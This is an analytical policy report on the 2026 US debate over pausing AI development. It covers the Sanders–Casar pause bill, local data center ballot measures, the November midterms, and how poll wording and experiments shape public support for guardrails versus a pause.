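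Other populists on the right stop short of supporting a pause. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs the group Humans First, is a prominent critic of data centers. But according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, she wants guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

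Sanders and the populist right both distrust large technology companies, but he also wants a new cabinet department and laws to redistribute the industry's profits. Many conservatives would reject those proposals even if they agreed with him about superintelligence. A bill containing only the ban would better test whether the alliance can produce votes.

Republicans in Congress have been more willing to resist data centers. In March 2026 the House Judiciary Committee was due to consider a bill to limit legal challenges to data center permits, but postponed it at the last minute amid divisions among Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, had also proposed the five-year moratorium on state AI laws.

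### Data center moratoria and local costs

Local voters have been far more willing than Congress to stop AI-related projects. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and all but one went against the data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers. Giella later reported that 46 of 47 measures nationwide had gone against data centers.

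Voters opposed data centers mostly for local reasons. Trapnell lists their demand for water and electricity, the land they take up, and the noise from their cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Supporters of data centers could offer jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

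These votes are weak evidence of support for a pause in AI development. A town that bans a data center gives up some jobs and tax revenue to avoid the noise and the strain on its grid, but its residents can still use AI models running elsewhere. A national pause on training would affect everyone's access to better AI, and if it worked, people would not see its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe.

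The local limits would not necessarily stop frontier training either. Suppose each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site at Ohio's 25-megawatt limit could then hold about 16,700 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they would reach the common threshold of 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (16,700 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^7 seconds

or just under six months. Companies could also build in towns that welcome them. Local bans would slow AI only if they became common enough to make sites scarce.

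The competition argument is weak in a town of a few thousand people, since no single data center decides whether the United States leads China. It becomes more plausible as a moratorium covers a larger area. When New York paused construction of AI data centers in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned "China wins" (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). A federal moratorium would be even more open to this argument, and only ten House members have supported one.

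That contrast fits the idea that people support a halt more readily when they get the benefits and most of the downsides fall on others. It does not prove the idea, because voters made the local decisions while politicians made the others, and because campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Still, support extends beyond a few towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

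David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want to pause AI itself and that the way to stop it is to target the chips. Some voters may well have used a data center measure to protest against AI because it was their only chance to do so. But the measures were not about AI training, so a parent worried about AI and someone annoyed by a noisy generator would have cast the same vote.

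### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Groups on both sides of the debate had prepared to spend heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early commitments do not show what each side eventually spent. Giella reports that Sanders urged Congress to stand up to "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying from technology companies.

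Several candidates who criticised AI companies or data centers won:

| Race | Winner | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown | Made data centers a central issue |
| Texas, Senate | James Talarico | Would end a state tax break for data centers |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa | Called for a moratorium on data centers |
| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | Backed proposals similar to Sanders's pause and ban |

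All four are Democrats. Talarico targeted a sales tax exemption whose cost was approaching $3.3 billion, according to research cited in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural voters saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centers. A pause on training would do little to resolve this complaint about public money.

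El-Sayed is the only winner in the table who had supported stopping AI development itself. *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026) reported that AI had already divided Michigan's Democratic primary, where he called for a public ownership stake in technology firms and his rivals proposed guardrails. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), on his campaign website, describes the plan for AI he published in October. But the three priorities in the site's main menu were getting money out of politics, putting money in people's pockets and Medicare for All. His victory shows that a candidate could support a pause and win a competitive state, but not that supporting a pause helped him.

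The other results are just as hard to interpret. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did well throughout Texas, so some of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI. Suppose Democrats gained six points across a state and a candidate who attacked data centers gained seven. Those attacks could explain at most one point of the gain, and that point could instead have come from the candidate being better known or facing a weaker opponent. News reports also give more attention to winners who talked about AI than to losers who did.

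In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", but that label was misleading because Husted had also sponsored a bill to protect children from AI chatbots. If the issue of AI did hurt Husted, his support for a popular guardrail was not enough to save him.

The results change who can put pressure on the companies. Gioino reports that Sanders is set to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI and jobs. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, says Sanders plans to reintroduce his pause bill next year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat, warned that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas could reveal a lot about how companies handle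 dangerous models, but would not stop the companies from training new ones.

### Replies from people who want regulation

Some people who object to a pause share its supporters' worries. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that restraints might instead target particular harms or build on product liability and export controls.

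Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, responds to the fear of job losses in *Congress shouldn't stop AI innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo) by proposing tax credits for employers that help train workers. He also points out that data centers and chip factories already need more skilled tradespeople than they can find. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the House in Michigan, proposed both a jobs programme and a pause, according to Roth's (2026) *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program*. Training could help people who lose their jobs to AI, but it wouldn't address a loss of control over AI, which is Sanders's other reason for wanting a pause.

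Casar has also answered people who oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He said that no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it leaves open what would happen if China kept developing AI.

His bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but the American pause would begin before any agreement. Pausing first would help the talks only if China responded by pausing too. Otherwise, the United States would have given up its best leverage before the talks began.

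## What polls and experiments show about framings

Supporters of a pause and supporters of guardrails can both accurately cite polls in which most Americans agree with them, because people's answers depend heavily on which policies a pollster offers and which drawbacks the pollster mentions. In December 2026, Newsweek quoted the best-known figure, 91% support for guardrails, just before describing Sanders's demand for a pause.

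### Guardrails, a slowdown, a pause and a ban

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of respondents said it was very important (74%) or somewhat important (17%) for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

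This question didn't specify a guardrail or a downside, so even Trump could have answered yes. The 91% result therefore shows that people like the idea of limits, but not which limits they would accept.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Support was almost as high as on the earlier question, and this result is more useful to a legislator because the question included both a requirement for companies and a possible drawback.

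Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and offered four answers. The most popular was to slow down. Fewer people chose the answer closest to a pause, "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll published that month, came to the same conclusion in its headline, which says that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

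Other pollsters have found much more support for a pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the bill by Sanders and Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, also ran a survey. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about a ban in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

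| Pollster | Sample | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Establishing guardrails | 91% call it important |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Independent standards, even if slower | 86% for, 9% against |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Slowing down, as one of four options | 47% |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
| Data for Progress (progressive) | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
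| Future of Life Institute (campaigner) | Adults, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute (campaigner) | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

The campaigners' interests may have influenced their wording, but the number of options could explain much of the gap between 30% and 68%. Someone whose first choice is a slowdown may still say yes to a pause when it is the only policy offered.

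Suppose everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also support the bill by Sanders and Casar. The other 38 points of the bill's 68% support would have to come from people who gave other answers. If they all came from the 47% who chose "slow down", about four in five of that group would also back a pause (38 / 47 ≈ 0.81). This estimate is rough because the firms polled different populations a couple of weeks apart, and Amodei published his essay in between. But the polls are consistent if a pause is many people's second choice.

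The public's reasons for worry may also favour guardrails. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Rules against misuse directly address the larger group's fear, while Sanders's case for a pause depends more on the fear of AI escaping control.

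### How the alternative changes the answer

The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked Americans about a ban on further AI research in two ways. According to *bernie sanders just dove head first* (2026), a reposted news article, they preferred regulation to a ban by 62% to 18%. When the only alternative to a ban was unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% chose no regulation.

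Support for the ban rose 12 points when regulation was not an option. Many of the people who had chosen regulation evidently disliked both extremes, and either split between them or refused to choose. A politician who presents the debate as a choice between a ban and doing nothing, which Whitesides called a false choice, will therefore make the country look evenly divided when most people agree on something in between.

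The AI Policy Institute also found that respondents preferred mandatory standards to either a ban or no regulation, but its wording favored the standards. It described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option with no regulation put all responsibility on users. Respondents chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a less favorable description of the standards would probably have narrowed the margin. The preference for rules over a ban is more credible because Searchlight also found it using different wording.

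Most polls are vague about the length of a pause, so they show little about how voters would react to a pause of six months compared with one of several years. A condition such as "until safety is proven" is just as vague, so two people could both support the Future of Life Institute's pause while imagining very different policies.

Support for slowing AI is a separate attitude from support for banning it, and some researchers measure both. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to test what predicted support for slowing development ("soft" regulation) and for banning AI systems ("strong" regulation). People who saw more risk in AI or trusted government more were more likely to favour both. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions.

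These results suggest that a frightening incident could raise support for both a slowdown and a ban, rather than moving people from one to the other. They also point to a difficulty for supporters of a federal pause, since a voter can be very worried about AI and still doubt that the government should have the power to stop it.

### How mentioning China changes the answer

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of Americans said it was important to stay ahead of China, and 81% said AI safety should come before innovation. Claims Journal points out that these answers leave unclear how people rank competition with China against safety. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC comes a little closer to showing this. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults rated keeping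 AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

When pollsters do make people choose, the answer depends on what Americans would get in return for a smaller lead:

- **A slowdown.** In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the lead first.
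- **Stricter rules.** In April 2026 a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead might go to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters.

The Politico result also contrasts sharply with the 86% who told Quinnipiac they would accept independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". Both questions mention slower development, but only Politico's adds that the United States might fall behind. Although the policies also differ, the gap is what we would expect if voters will accept delay itself but dislike losing to a rival.

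Mentioning competition with China does not always persuade voters to favor rapid AI development. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten registered voters chose careful development, to manage risks to the United States, over rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. However, although Fox tied only the rapid option to staying ahead, respondents could have assumed that a careful country would keep its lead.

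America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tried to measure the effect of the competition argument in an older survey. It asked people whether they preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share who wanted maximum speed rose by 14 points to 33%, but half still preferred limits on American AI development.

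A 14-point shift is large enough to give politicians good reason to keep using the argument. But every respondent heard about China, so there was no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster wanted, or because being asked twice made them think harder. Respondents also heard no counterargument, while voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides.

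### What experiments have tested

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each proposal had three features:

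1. **Its aim**, which was either innovation or safety.
2. **Who would be in charge**, which was either government or the technology companies.
3. **The level**, which was either national or international.

Participants compared pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. If both aims appeared equally often, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either other feature. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. They also preferred government control to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

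This is good evidence that people care about safety even when they have to weigh it against other features, but weaker evidence about framing. A proposal that aims at safety is a different policy from one that aims at innovation, so the content changed along with the label, as it did between California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Every proposal was also a form of regulation, so nobody could choose a pause.

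An experiment by Heinrich and Witko, which Bullock and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing a message. Presenting AI as a cause of job losses increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. If the finding holds for the wider electorate, Sanders's emphasis on jobs may work best with voters who already follow the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe, but the researchers did not measure support for a law.

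Legislators may respond differently from the public. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. They randomly varied whether the email told a story or gave expert information, and whether it stressed the ethics of AI or economic competition. Some legislators received a plainer message for comparison. The study measured engagement, such as whether legislators clicked a link to learn more.

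Stories and expert information both attracted more engagement than the plain message, and did about equally well. Legislators were about as interested in ethics as in competition, which suggests that they don't listen only to economic arguments. But a click doesn't commit a legislator to supporting any bill on AI, and often a member of staff makes it. The emails also went out before ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue, when few legislators had taken a public position they would need to defend.

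None of these experiments compares arguments for a pause. A direct test would ask everyone about the same policy, say a one-year halt to training frontier models, and randomly vary the reason for it. One group could read about national security, another about jobs, another about children and another about loss of control. Half of each group would then read that China might continue. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

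1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. Such an experiment would easily detect a shift as large as the one America's New Majority Project found. It could miss an effect of two or three points, which might still decide a close election.

### What legislators talk about

In a September 2026 study of how politicians themselves discuss AI, Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work, and to classify what each speaker wanted done. The shares below are of all the responses that speakers mentioned:

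| Response | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, support for firms, public AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Politicians who talked about AI and work were about two and a half times as likely to propose speeding adoption as restricting it. Competitiveness is a common theme in such proposals, but Chueri and Törnberg include it in broader categories. The 55.2% also covers politicians who want to build data centers or modernise public services for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, so it does not measure how often politicians make the competition argument.

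The study also combines guardrails and pauses in one category, regulation and restriction. That category would include both a speaker who wanted workers to have a say over monitoring software and one who wanted a moratorium. Support for an outright halt was therefore below 21.8%, though we can't tell by how much.

Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity. The radical left most clearly supported restriction. Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. Ministers may be more optimistic because they will get the credit for growth, or because companies lobby them harder. Politicians who criticise AI in opposition may become less critical once they govern.

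Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026. That figure leaves out speeches about AI in other contexts, such as security and children's safety. Still, most parliaments have hardly begun to debate AI's effect on jobs, which worries many voters.

### Why public support has not become law

Polls showed public support for regulation well before September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey of 1,320 adults ended on 19 July, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

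One explanation for Congress's inaction is that voters care more about other issues. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that in July, likely voters named threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%) as their top issues, leaving 16% for everything else. In October, after the warnings, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025, but AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

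But voters still care about AI. In May, 77% told Fox News that federal action on AI was extremely or very urgent. In September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). These answers are compatible with a low ranking. A voter can sincerely want AI rules and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, so the candidate can ignore AI without losing that vote.

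Loyalty to party leaders also matters, especially for Republicans. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, shows how closely the parties agree on priorities and how far apart they are on the president:

| *Trump and AI* (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety first in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Put innovation first | 10% | 18% | 10% |
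| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of Trump's AI policy | 86% | 18% | 50% |

A Republican legislator who supports a safety bill is therefore close to most Republican voters on the issue, but may have to oppose a president whom 77% of those voters approve of. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, reports that in May only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. Since 42% of Republicans had no opinion on Trump's AI policy, many might accept new rules if he endorsed them.

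Neither party can be sure it will get credit for acting. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on AI (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead 42% to 29%, while the other 29% saw no difference or gave no opinion. Voters whose views are this unsettled could be persuaded, but they could also punish a politician who took a risk. When Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates in August about Sanders's proposed pause, they avoided the question (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

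Companies, by contrast, know what they want and have a lot of money at stake. The Claims Journal article reports that on 29 September Trump announced an agreement with Silicon Valley leaders after a White House lunch. The companies would adopt voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, instead of facing new federal rules. A Quinnipiac poll completed two days earlier found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

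Common Dreams reported that in a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. This is evidence that voters distrust the industry, but it doesn't show what lobbying achieved. Still, a company that could lose billions of dollars will study every clause of a bill, while most of the bill's supporters will never hear that it stalled in committee.

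Legislators may also have different preferences from the people they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most members of Congress fit that description. But the same group was more inclined to prefer government control to company control, so social background can't easily explain why legislators would leave safety to the companies.

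Agreement on regulation weakens when people have to choose the details. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules. But 54% wanted the government to create those rules and 53% wanted companies to create shared ones, so some people evidently supported both. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules. The Annenberg Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, compared with the 65% who thought government had done too little.

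Some details are popular, however. In a Gallup poll, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests, and Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards. Disagreement among voters therefore can't explain why Congress has not required outside testing. Voters are much less united about which institution should be in charge, and that disagreement better explains the disputes in the Senate talks over who would run the tests and whether federal rules should override state laws.
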